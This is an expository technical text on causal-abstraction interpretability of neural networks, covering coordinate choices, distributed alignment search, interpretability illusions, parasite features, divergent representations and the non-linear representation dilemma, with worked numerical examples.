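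A language model's predictions don't determine the choice of coordinates. The model scores each possible next word by taking the ordinary inner product of a context vector λ and a word vector γ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that we can replace γ with A(γ − γ₀) and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, for any invertible A and any fixed vector γ₀. The matrices cancel, and the shift changes every word's score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same.

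The causal inner product is one proposal for resolving this. It aims to make two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes it from Σ, the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

If we change the coordinates by A, then Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the A's cancel. Angles defined this way therefore survive any stretching.

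However, they depend on which vectors supply the covariance. Applied to the conjunction network's activations, the same formula makes the two tilted axes perpendicular if the two features occur independently, each in half of the inputs, and the swap is then correct even after rescaling. If the features agree in 80% of the inputs, their correlation is 0.6, and the complement of the first axis tilts to (0.6, 1). Swapping the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 0) then gives (0.4, 0) instead of (1, 0). As the correlation approaches 1, the complement approaches the diagonal and the effect of this swap shrinks to zero. This would be a problem for negation if "not" mostly occurred in critical reviews, because the formula would count part of the negation as criticism.

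*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a similar inner product for a model's internal activations, estimated from 100,000 activation vectors on Wikipedia text. Under the ordinary inner product, even unrelated vectors had similar directions because they shared a dominant component, whereas under the new one, angles between vectors centred near 90 degrees across models and layers. This is only weak evidence that the new inner product is the right choice, because the formula evens out the spread of the activations in all directions, and random vectors spread evenly over thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The formula also averages products of activations without first subtracting the average activation, so it depends on where the origin is.

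Another approach is to define distance by the model's behaviour. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, see no reason to assume that the ordinary distance is correct, and treat two context vectors as close if they lead to similar predictions. They also distinguish a direction that measures a concept from a direction that changes it. A linear probe, a simple classifier for a concept, gives a measuring direction, but researchers often add that direction to the activation as if it were a direction of change. The two transform differently when the coordinates change. If a matrix A multiplies the activations, a direction of change u becomes Au, but a measuring direction w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. A one-dimensional rotation search uses the same vector to measure the concept and to change it.

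Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe to the average word vector that the model predicts and then finds the context vector that produces the new average. They prove that this context vector changes the predictions less than any other with the same probe score, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions. If the predictions also separate cleanly into the concept and everything else, dual steering changes everything else as little as possible. For "He is my", changing male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and keep the probability of "friend" the same. In an example with Gemma-3-4B, ordinary steering towards third-person verbs moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

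This geometry isn't flat, so no single inner product fits every context vector. The theorem also covers only vectors that feed directly into a softmax. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) applies a similar idea to internal activations, comparing straight-line steering with paths that follow the model's natural activations or outputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the idea that concepts correspond to directions covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

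### Keeping each variable in its own block

The derivation at the start allowed any invertible matrix because we rewrote the swap to match. But the rewritten swap may no longer consist of overwriting one group of coordinates. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask which changes of coordinates keep this structure. They divide the coordinates into blocks and assume that:

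- the network's representation and the high-level model are both deterministic causal models, and the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the representation;
- each high-level variable depends on one block only;
- interventions set complete blocks to fixed values;
- the researcher updates the record of which block belongs to which variable when the coordinates change.

Under these conditions, a change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it applies an invertible, possibly non-linear change within each block and then reorders the coordinates. The reordering may scatter a block's coordinates, as long as the researcher keeps track of them. The proof that no other change works in general uses a high-level model whose variables record the full contents of the blocks. If each variable still depends on only one group of new coordinates, the change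 cannot have mixed the blocks.

Mixing features breaks the structure. For example, suppose the features x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. Let y₁ be 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they are equal, and let y₂ = x₂. This change is invertible, but making the first feature absent (setting x₁ to 0) now means copying y₂ into y₁ instead of inserting a fixed value. Reading the first feature also now requires both coordinates. The swap that held the diagonal fixed mixed blocks in a similar way, by replacing the first feature with the difference between the two.

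A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose the first block contains x₁ and x₂, the second contains x₃ and x₄, and the high-level variables record only whether the two values in each block differ. Flipping both x₁ and x₂ whenever x₃ is 1 mixes the blocks, but x₁ and x₂ still differ exactly when they did before. So the theorem doesn't show that a search has failed whenever two alignments are related by a mixing change.

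The theorem fits subspace swaps fairly well. On the neuron axes, a swap overwrites only part of what each neuron computes, but on the aligned axes it overwrites a complete block. If A acts separately on the subspace and its complement, APA⁻¹ equals P, so the original swap stays the same. However, DAS results are rarely exact, and Zaghw and colleagues leave approximate abstractions to future work.

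They illustrate the theorem with autoencoders trained on artificial data with two known concepts, each with its own two-dimensional block. They changed a concept in one autoencoder and transferred the edit to others by fitting a map between matching blocks. The error was at most 0.012 on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing unedited data. But only four of the ten other autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to be included, and the autoencoders' design matched the process that generated the data.

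The experiment also required a choice of distance. Many block contents corresponded to the same value of a concept, so the researchers chose the contents nearest to the current ones by ordinary distance. A swap avoids this choice by copying the block's contents from the source, but this also copies any other information the block holds.

Stretching often doesn't affect comparisons between separately trained networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm by measuring how well a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. On the task of choosing between "John" and "Mary", average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia model family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier evidence that the families use different circuits. Because the linear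 map can stretch as well as rotate, two networks can score highly even if a rotation search finds a subspace for "no negation" in only one of them.

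## When the learned subspace creates the dependence it reports

A swap changes the output only if the base and the source differ within the subspace and later layers respond to that difference. When the subspace holds a variable that the network uses, the same direction meets both conditions. But a search judged only by outputs can also succeed by combining two unrelated directions, one that varies with the feature and one that later layers respond to. The feature's absence then appears to cause the output, even if the network doesn't use the feature.

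### A dormant pathway in three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that has three hidden neurons. For an input x, the activation vector and the output are

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

so the output always equals x. Read x = 1 as "the feature is present" and x = 0 as "the feature is absent". The first neuron tracks the feature but has no outgoing weight, which makes it a causally disconnected direction. The second neuron could change the output, but it is 0 for every input, which makes it a dormant direction. Only the third neuron carries the feature to the output.

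We next use the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (0.71, 0.71, 0), to remove an absence. The base is x = 0 and the source is x = 1.

1. The activation vectors are (0, 0, 0) for the base and (1, 0, 1) for the source.
2. Their difference is (1, 0, 1). Its coordinate along the mixed direction is 0.71, so its projection is (0.5, 0.5, 0).
3. Adding the projection to the base gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output is 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1.

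The output changes from 0 to 1, as if the feature were present. The swap can also install the feature's absence: with x = 1 as the base and x = 0 as the source, it gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0. The mixed direction therefore gets a perfect score both ways, although the third neuron keeps its base value. The swap changes the output by setting the second neuron to 0.5 or −0.5, values that neither input produces.

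Swapping either of the first two neurons alone has no effect, because the first does not affect the output and the second has the same value in the base and the source. If the learned direction makes an angle α with the first neuron's axis, the swap changes the second neuron by cos α × sin α times the difference in the first neuron between the source and the base. This product is largest at 45 degrees, so a search that rewards large effects will favour an even mix of the two neurons.

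### Name positions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 small on the name task. In this task, the model should complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. The model relies partly on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal into the residual stream, and the name movers in later layers read it. Earlier work had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing.

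The researchers ran a one-dimensional DAS search in that block and another in the residual stream just after it. A successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured the model's preference for the right name in log-odds and calculated what percentage of it each swap removed. A figure above 100% means the average preference reversed.

The block has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues could therefore split the learned direction into a disconnected part and a remainder, and swap along the remainder alone. The residual stream has no fully disconnected dimensions, so there they removed the part of the direction that the name movers don't read.

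| What the swap replaced | MLP block: preference removed | MLP block: predictions changed | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Entire activation vector | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the entire block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. The researchers had computed, without DAS, the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention. Its cosine similarity with the direction DAS found in the residual stream was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions in that space.

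The search found a direction with an even stronger effect after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Larger subspaces don't avoid the problem, since 100-dimensional ones in the same block behaved in much the same way.

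In a second experiment, on factual recall, the researchers swapped one direction in an MLP block of GPT-2 XL, using a sentence about the Colosseum as the source. The swap could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the entire block.

### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these directions interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part, because the activations that inputs produce can have components in dimensions that later layers ignore.

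Wu and colleagues use the example of the third neuron in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine route. Moving along (0, −1, 2) doesn't change the output, since 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. Removing this component from the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). For the base x = 1 and the source x = 5, Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The genuine direction would then fail the test.

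That figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length one. A projection requires a direction of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. The mixed direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector along the same line. Without the rescaling, the genuine direction keeps 20% of its effect and the mixed one keeps 40%. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test doesn't work in this network, though not for the reason they give. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block has 768 outputs and different directions can leave different remainders.

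Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of about 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. They also regard a swap that changes only 4% of predictions as a failure to find anything, and a researcher who reported IIA would not have claimed that the block held the name positions. Makelov and colleagues respond in their paper that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the prediction. Studies that measure log-odds, such as the one on missing fillers, could also mistake a direction like the one in the MLP block for a partial success.

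The criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that this shows only that some direction can reproduce the source's answer. The name experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, objects and places and a new template.

The remaining disagreement is over which description of the network to prefer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate the small network's axes so that the mixed direction becomes an axis. On the new axes, that direction carries x from input to output, while the third neuron becomes a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. Both sets of axes describe the network's behaviour correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore see two valid abstractions of one network, much as x − x + x contains two copies of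 x, either of which could account for the result.

Makelov and colleagues reply that the corresponding rotation in a language model would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream. They think this would make explanations worse, since MLP blocks and attention heads have different functions. They also consider whether the MLP block contains two subspaces that encode the name positions and cancel each other out. A swap would then reveal one of them by disrupting the cancellation. They find this unlikely because the same would have to be true of nearly every block between two communicating components, and the experiment with random weights supports their view. But their argument relies on the architecture's division into components, so it doesn't apply to a change of coordinates within a single layer, which preserves that division.

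### Parasite features

The directions in the MLP block worked through a disconnected part. Sutter and colleagues show that the problem is more general, because the direction that tracks the feature may serve another purpose in the network, and the direction that changes the output may be active in normal operation. They call the result a parasite feature.

Suppose a model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights. The model's behavior doesn't change. Yet a swap along a direction halfway between the gender neuron and the number direction would make gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

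Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can produce such a result under three conditions:

- Discrimination: along some direction, the coordinate is above δ_disc for every input that has the feature and below −δ_disc for every input that lacks it.
- Steerability: along another direction, a coordinate above δ_steer guarantees one output and a coordinate below −δ_steer guarantees the other.
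- Sufficient separation: gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

In the third condition, the gap is the smallest distance between any input's steering coordinate and a steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between inputs with the same feature value, and max is the largest absolute value of the steering coordinate. The steering and discriminative directions must not be parallel, but they can be perpendicular and unrelated.

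The proof relies on the fact that a linear map can measure a difference along one direction, r, and add it along another, w:

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

In an example layer, the discriminative coordinate lies between 0.9 and 1.1 when the feature is present and between −1.1 and −0.9 when it is absent. The steering coordinate lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for every input, and the steering thresholds are 2 and −2. The gap is 1.5 and the spread is 0.2, so their ratio is 7.5. The condition requires only (0.5 + 2) / 1.8, or about 1.4.

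We can choose a map whose swap adds twice the discriminative difference to the steering coordinate. If the base lacks the feature and the source has it, the difference is at least 1.8, so the steering coordinate rises by at least 3.6 and ends up above 2. If the base has the feature and the source lacks it, the coordinate falls below −2 by the same reasoning. If both inputs have the feature or both lack it, the coordinate moves by at most 0.4 and crosses neither threshold. Every swap therefore has the intended effect, even though the steering coordinate carried no information about the feature before the swap.

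(Swaps between inputs that agree leave the output as it was. They match the high-level model only if the network already did so on unaltered inputs, which the proof takes for granted.)

A rotation has to use the same direction to measure the difference and to add it, so it can't amplify the difference. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. δ_disc must be greater than max + δ_steer, and the spreads along the two directions must add up to less than twice the gap. The example fails the first condition, because δ_disc is 0.9 and max + δ_steer is 2.5.

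However, this protection can depend on how the network is written. Suppose the discriminative coordinate is the activation of one neuron in a layer that allows rescaling. If we make that activation four times as large and adjust the next layer to compensate, δ_disc becomes 3.6, and the spreads add up to 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, which is less than 3. Both conditions now hold, so a rotation can also find the parasite.

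### Gender, verbs and carries

Sutter and colleagues tested whether trained models meet such conditions by giving DAS a task that no competent speaker would learn. The high-level model makes the verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, so it predicts "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are". They used the language model Pythia-1b, which handles ordinary gender and number agreement well.

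The alignment map was only slightly more expressive than a rotation. It rotated the activation vector, applied an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates, and swapped one of them. On held-out pairs, this gave gender strong control over the verb's number. Ordinary rotations had a weaker effect.

Rotations were not always weaker, though. In GPT-2 medium, the best layer's log-odds score was 2.53 with a rotation and 2.46 with the more expressive map, so either map could shift the odds between singular and plural verbs by a factor of about 12. In Qwen2-1.5b, the rotation scored 2.03 and the more expressive map 2.83. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations had found parasites in these models. If they had, restricting the search to rotations is a weaker safeguard than the Pythia results suggest.

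Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so a subspace that creates this dependence is unlikely to mislead anyone. The second task is more worrying because its high-level model, ordinary addition with a carry, is plausible. If the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, swapping in the source's no-carry value should change the answer from 91 to 81.

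Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of such two-digit additions, but the *MIB* benchmark had found no rotation that aligned a subspace with the carry. Sutter and colleagues trained the slightly more expressive map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. With this map, they could control the answer by swapping one dimension in layer 20, which by the usual standard meant they had found the carry variable.

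Three further results suggest that they had not. First, they mapped the output across the two-dimensional space containing the swapped coordinate by moving test inputs to points throughout it and recording how the answer changed. Inputs with and without a carry formed separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer changed by 10 only when inputs moved along the other diagonal. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. There, singular and plural inputs each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

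Second, removing both dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average (±0.13). Removing a subspace that held the carry should have lowered accuracy much more, since a wrong carry makes the answer wrong by 10.

Third, they retrained the map to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. Every version succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. Llama can't be using a carry of 1 to add each of these amounts, so the map must be creating the connection. This is the most convincing of the three results, because it makes success with a change of 10 unsurprising.

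Sutter and colleagues obtained a similar result for sentiment. In sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", the adjectives should determine whether the review is positive. But a trained map made Llama's judgement depend on the topic (food or entertainment), making the target label 37 times as likely relative to the other. In a study of restaurant reviews, a trained map could create the same kind of false dependence on "negation is absent".

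Finding a parasite does not show that the network lacks the variable. Llama may still represent carries in a non-linear form, or elsewhere.

### States that the network never reaches by itself

In the three-neuron network, the swap worked by giving the second neuron a value that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how often interventions create such states, which it calls divergent representations.

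Even simple swaps can create activations outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activation vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex shapes for which no swap can produce a point outside the shape. It also measured the altered activations in published experiments that used Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoders and average differences between groups. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from one another.

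Some of this divergence is harmless. If a change lies entirely in dimensions that later layers ignore, the outputs remain the same. The harmful kind activates what the paper calls a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs of the relevant kind. One of its examples shows a related problem, in which a swap disturbs two parts that normally cancel. A layer's decision depends on the sign of

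y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂, so those two neurons never affect the decision. Let the base be (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The decision changes to match the source, although the swap left the two neurons that determine it untouched. The paper considers exact cancellation of this sort unlikely in practical models.

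A divergent state can also seem harmless until the context changes. In another constructed network, an altered state produces the intended answer, A, while a context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75, it produces C, which unaltered inputs produce only when the value exceeds 1. Testing in a single context would not reveal this change.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training of the alignment map. Suppose a swap should produce a favourable review without a negation. The researcher collects natural activation vectors for inputs with exactly those properties and averages them. Training then penalises the distance between the altered vector, h_new, and this average, h_CL:

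L_CL = ½‖h_new − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_CL)

The second term rewards the two vectors for pointing in similar directions. An adjustable weight ε sets how much the penalty counts relative to the usual DAS loss.

The paper tried this on the Alpaca model's price comparisons. With small values of ε, the altered activations moved closer to natural ones and IIA did not fall. In artificial data with ten classes, training on a modified penalty alone, without the usual DAS loss, reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA at 0.999 instead of 0.997. These maps also transferred better to classes left out of their training. Across runs, lower divergence correlated with higher accuracy on those classes.

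This is encouraging, but the paper acknowledges that less divergence doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, and the evidence on transfer comes only from artificial data. The method also needs natural examples of the intended combination to average, so it can't be used for a combination that the high-level model allows but no input produces, such as a price that is both below the lower bound and above the upper one.

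### Checking a learned subspace

Removing a subspace that the network doesn't use should do no harm, but testing this by ablation also requires choosing a value for "off". For x = 1 in the three-neuron network, zeroing the mixed direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, so the direction looks necessary. But zero is also the direction's value when the feature is absent, so this ablation repeats the misleading swap. Zeroing the first two neurons together gives (0, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, which shows that the network doesn't need the direction for this input. Sutter and colleagues likewise removed both dimensions of their space rather than only the one they had swapped.

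Ablation can also make a subspace that the network uses look unimportant. Sutter and colleagues note that later components may compensate, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the subspace is unused. The drop in the carry experiment may not have been chance, since 98.8% is below the average for random subspaces by about two and a half times the reported variation. And ablation can't be applied to the task with gender and verbs, because Pythia never followed that task's rule. If the steering direction has another use, removing it could harm the network even though the supposed feature plays no role.

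Mapping the output avoids having to choose a single replacement value, and it shows whether inputs with and without the feature already lie in regions that produce different outputs. Sutter and colleagues treat perpendicular discriminative and steering directions as a further sign of a parasite, but rescaling can change the angle between them. An invertible change of coordinates doesn't change which inputs lie in which region, so the regions are safer to rely on than the angle. However, a 256-dimensional negation subspace is too large to map point by point.

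A similar but easier check is to swap a larger space that contains the learned direction. Copying both of the first two neurons from x = 1 into x = 0 gives (1, 0, 0), and the output stays at 0. Swapping the mixed direction had an effect only because it separated two things that normally occur together, a difference in the first neuron and no difference in the second. Swapping the entire MLP block in GPT-2 tested the same thing. But real contributions that cancel each other would also disappear in such a swap, so the result needs support from other evidence.

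Measuring closeness to natural states would reveal the mixed direction in the small network, because the second neuron takes values it never normally has. The check works less well for parasites. Sutter and colleagues point out that the network may normally produce the altered vector, but from different inputs. For example, while processing a sentence about one woman, the network might end up in a state that normally follows a plural subject. The usual measures also rely on ordinary distance, so rescaling the neurons can change how close a state appears.

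Testing on new inputs is essential for detecting overfitting, and it would probably have shown that the directions Makelov and colleagues trained on single pairs of facts were overfitted. But it doesn't show whether the network itself makes the connection, because a subspace that creates the connection can also generalise well if both of the directions it combines do. The direction for name positions worked with unfamiliar names and a new template, and the carry swaps worked on additions not used in the search.

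A researcher can test whether training created the dependence by training the same map towards targets that the network has no reason to compute, such as the additions of 1 to 9 used to check the carry. For negation, the researcher could try to make the absence of "not" control the tense of the next verb. If that worked as well as controlling the review's label, the original score would be poor evidence that the label depends on the absence. If it failed, the original score would be stronger evidence, provided that both searches used the same layer, number of dimensions and amount of training, and that the model has a direction that controls tense at that layer.

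## How much freedom the alignment map may have

Distributed alignment search usually learns a rotation, but causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, including one that bends or scrambles activation space.

Some variables may need this extra freedom. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes which symbol it stands for, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. No rotation can give direction and magnitude separate coordinates, so a rotation search could miss an absence encoded this way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

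Allowing every invertible function would remove this risk, but the test would then succeed for almost any variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved this before the work on parasite features appeared.

### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

The theorem concerns a network and any high-level model that solves the same task. Under five assumptions, some alignment map makes every swap in the network produce the output that the high-level model predicts:

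1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images, but not of inputs made of arbitrary real numbers.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation vector in any layer, so the vector always identifies the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector from which the later layers produce it, without a tie.
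4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the order in which the high-level model computes them, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights and exact arithmetic satisfies the second with probability 1. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two identical activation vectors. The third can fail in a language model whose vocabulary includes words that the model can never rank first, though this seems to be rare in practice.

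The proof amounts to building a very large lookup table. Suppose a network correctly labels four restaurant reviews: "the food was good", "the food was not good", "the soup was good" and "the soup was not good". We invent a high-level model with a variable called Soup, which is true if the review mentions soup. The model works out the correct label from the words, but reverses it if Soup doesn't match the words. In an unaltered run, Soup always matches the words, so the model solves the task. If we set Soup to "true" for "the food was good", it no longer matches and the label becomes unfavourable. So in this model, the absence of soup is a cause of the favourable label.

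To make the network match, let the alignment map turn the activation vector of review n into the coordinates (n, n). The first coordinate belongs to Soup and the second is the complement. Swapping Soup into review 1 gives these results:

| Source review | Coordinates after the swap | Soup | Label the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | false | favourable |
| 2 | (2, 1) | false | favourable |
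| 3 | (3, 1) | true | unfavourable |
| 4 | (4, 1) | true | unfavourable |

The coordinates (1, 1) convert back to review 1's activation vector, which the network already labels correctly. But no review has the coordinates (3, 1), so we can choose which vector they convert back to. The two numbers identify the source and the base, which determine the label that the model predicts. For (3, 1) that label is "unfavourable", so we pick an unused vector that the later layers label "unfavourable". Doing the same for all 12 mixed pairs makes all 16 swaps succeed, and the map stays invertible because each pair gets a different vector.

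The general proof does this for every input at once. Unused vectors never run out, because any vector that clearly leads to some output has uncountably many nearby vectors that lead to the same output, and a countable set of inputs can't use them all. If the high-level model has variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer, and the leftover neurons store the earlier variables.

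The rule about soup exists only in the map. The network supplies only a different vector for each input and some vectors that produce each output. The same construction works for any variable in any high-level model that solves the task. If the high-level model predicts that removing an absence changes the output, some map makes the network's output change too. With unrestricted maps, a successful swap of "negation = false" is therefore no better evidence than a successful swap of "soup = false".

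### What trained maps achieved

A search might not find such a map. For 1,000 reviews, the table would need 999,000 entries for mixed pairs, and it would have no entry for any other review. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

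They therefore tried to learn such maps with reversible networks. One layer of a reversible network splits a vector into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

F and G can be any functions, including neural networks that are not invertible. Subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ recovers x₂, and subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ then recovers x₁. Stacking several of these layers gives a complicated map that is still easy to reverse.

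Sutter and colleagues first compared three kinds of map on the hierarchical equality task, with its two pairs of objects, using a network with 16 neurons per layer. Choosing whole neurons generally gave the lowest IIA. Rotations did better but got much worse in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. The third map, a reversible network with ten layers, scored nearly perfectly in every layer on pairs it had not seen in training. The finding that the equality variables are easier to locate in early layers therefore depends on the choice of map.

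The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights. In the original experiments, rotations did not raise IIA on small untrained networks, so the high scores came from the maps' extra freedom.

For one high-level model, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, even the reversible networks. This model copies the first object into a variable and does all the comparisons afterwards. A reversible network trained on only 1,000 pairs scored over 99% on those same pairs, but with 1.28 million, apparently too many to memorise, it never exceeded 55% even on the training data.

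Distances between activation vectors suggest why. In the third layer, the smallest distance between inputs that agreed on both equalities was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that didn't. The network still encoded the objects' identities, but only in tiny differences that were hard to recover with the map. A low score therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

### Untrained language models

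Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models. They used the name task from the GPT-2 experiments, with a high-level variable for whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched the middle layer of each of four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and swapped half of the layer's dimensions.

Reversible networks gave near-perfect IIA on untrained models of all four sizes. Sutter and colleagues could align the two smallest models even though they never learned the task, but the alignment was less accurate after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage. The scores for rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

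These untrained models violate the theorem's fifth assumption because they can't do the task. No map can correct their answers on unaltered inputs, because swapping an input's content into itself restores the original vector. But a swap between two different inputs can produce a new vector, and the map can learn to produce one that leads to the right name. A high IIA can therefore reflect what the map learned during the search.

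The training and test sentences in these experiments differed but shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they found no successful map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a rotation scored reasonably well. The earlier maps for the untrained model had probably relied on particular names.

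The search failed for one of five further training seeds. Even complex maps did not align that trained model, although it had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had trained the map poorly. In one untrained model, the loss barely moved for thousands of steps and then suddenly dropped, so stopping a search early could make it seem that no successful map exists.

### Abstraction relative to a class of maps

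Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any invertible map, they learn almost nothing from a successful alignment. Between these extremes, more complex maps give higher scores, and researchers have no agreed way to decide how much complexity to allow. Because the scores for rotations tracked the models' ability on the name task, Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour rotations there, but acknowledge that they can't justify this formally.

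Geiger and colleagues respond by making the class of permitted maps part of the definition. A network implements a high-level model relative to a class C if some map in C re-expresses its activations so that groups of the new coordinates behave like the model's variables. The claim that a network implements a model with a variable for negation is substantial if C contains only rotations, but if C contains every invertible function, it follows from the theorem for any network that meets the assumptions.

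They compare the theorem to an older problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that simple theories of computation are trivial, because they count far too many physical systems as carrying out a given computation. David Chalmers tried to avoid this by requiring the causal relations between a system's parts to match those in the computation. The new theorem is a stronger challenge, because the contrived maps meet the causal requirement too.

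Even so, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept contrived maps as implementations. Someone with the map for Soup could control the network's label in the way the high-level model predicts. In a model with several variables, they could also change one without changing the others. If causal explanation consists only in such control, a contrived map provides everything an explanation needs.

On their view, a contrived map may lack explanatory value. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, they may train it further, and tasks such as "judge whether a review is favourable" have no precise boundary. A good explanation should therefore help predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If the child has learned a general method for comparing relations, we would expect it to work for arrows too, and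 if it didn't, we would conclude that the method was less general than we thought.

A map that reflects how a network works should assign the right values to unfamiliar inputs, while an arbitrary map probably won't. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

### Can prediction rule out contrived maps?

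The argument from control is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. Whether the absence of "not" matters to a network is a question about the network's own processing. Control through a map shows what the network and the map can do together. The Soup map gives control because its table contains the required answers, and maps gave similar control over untrained Pythia models.

The argument from prediction is more promising. The experiment with separate names supports it, because testing on new names distinguished a trained model from an untrained one, while testing on new sentences had not. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that contrived maps are hard to find, and write that reversible networks could not learn them. But the reversible networks failed only for the high-level model that copies the first object. They learned successful maps for the other high-level models, including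 on untrained networks.

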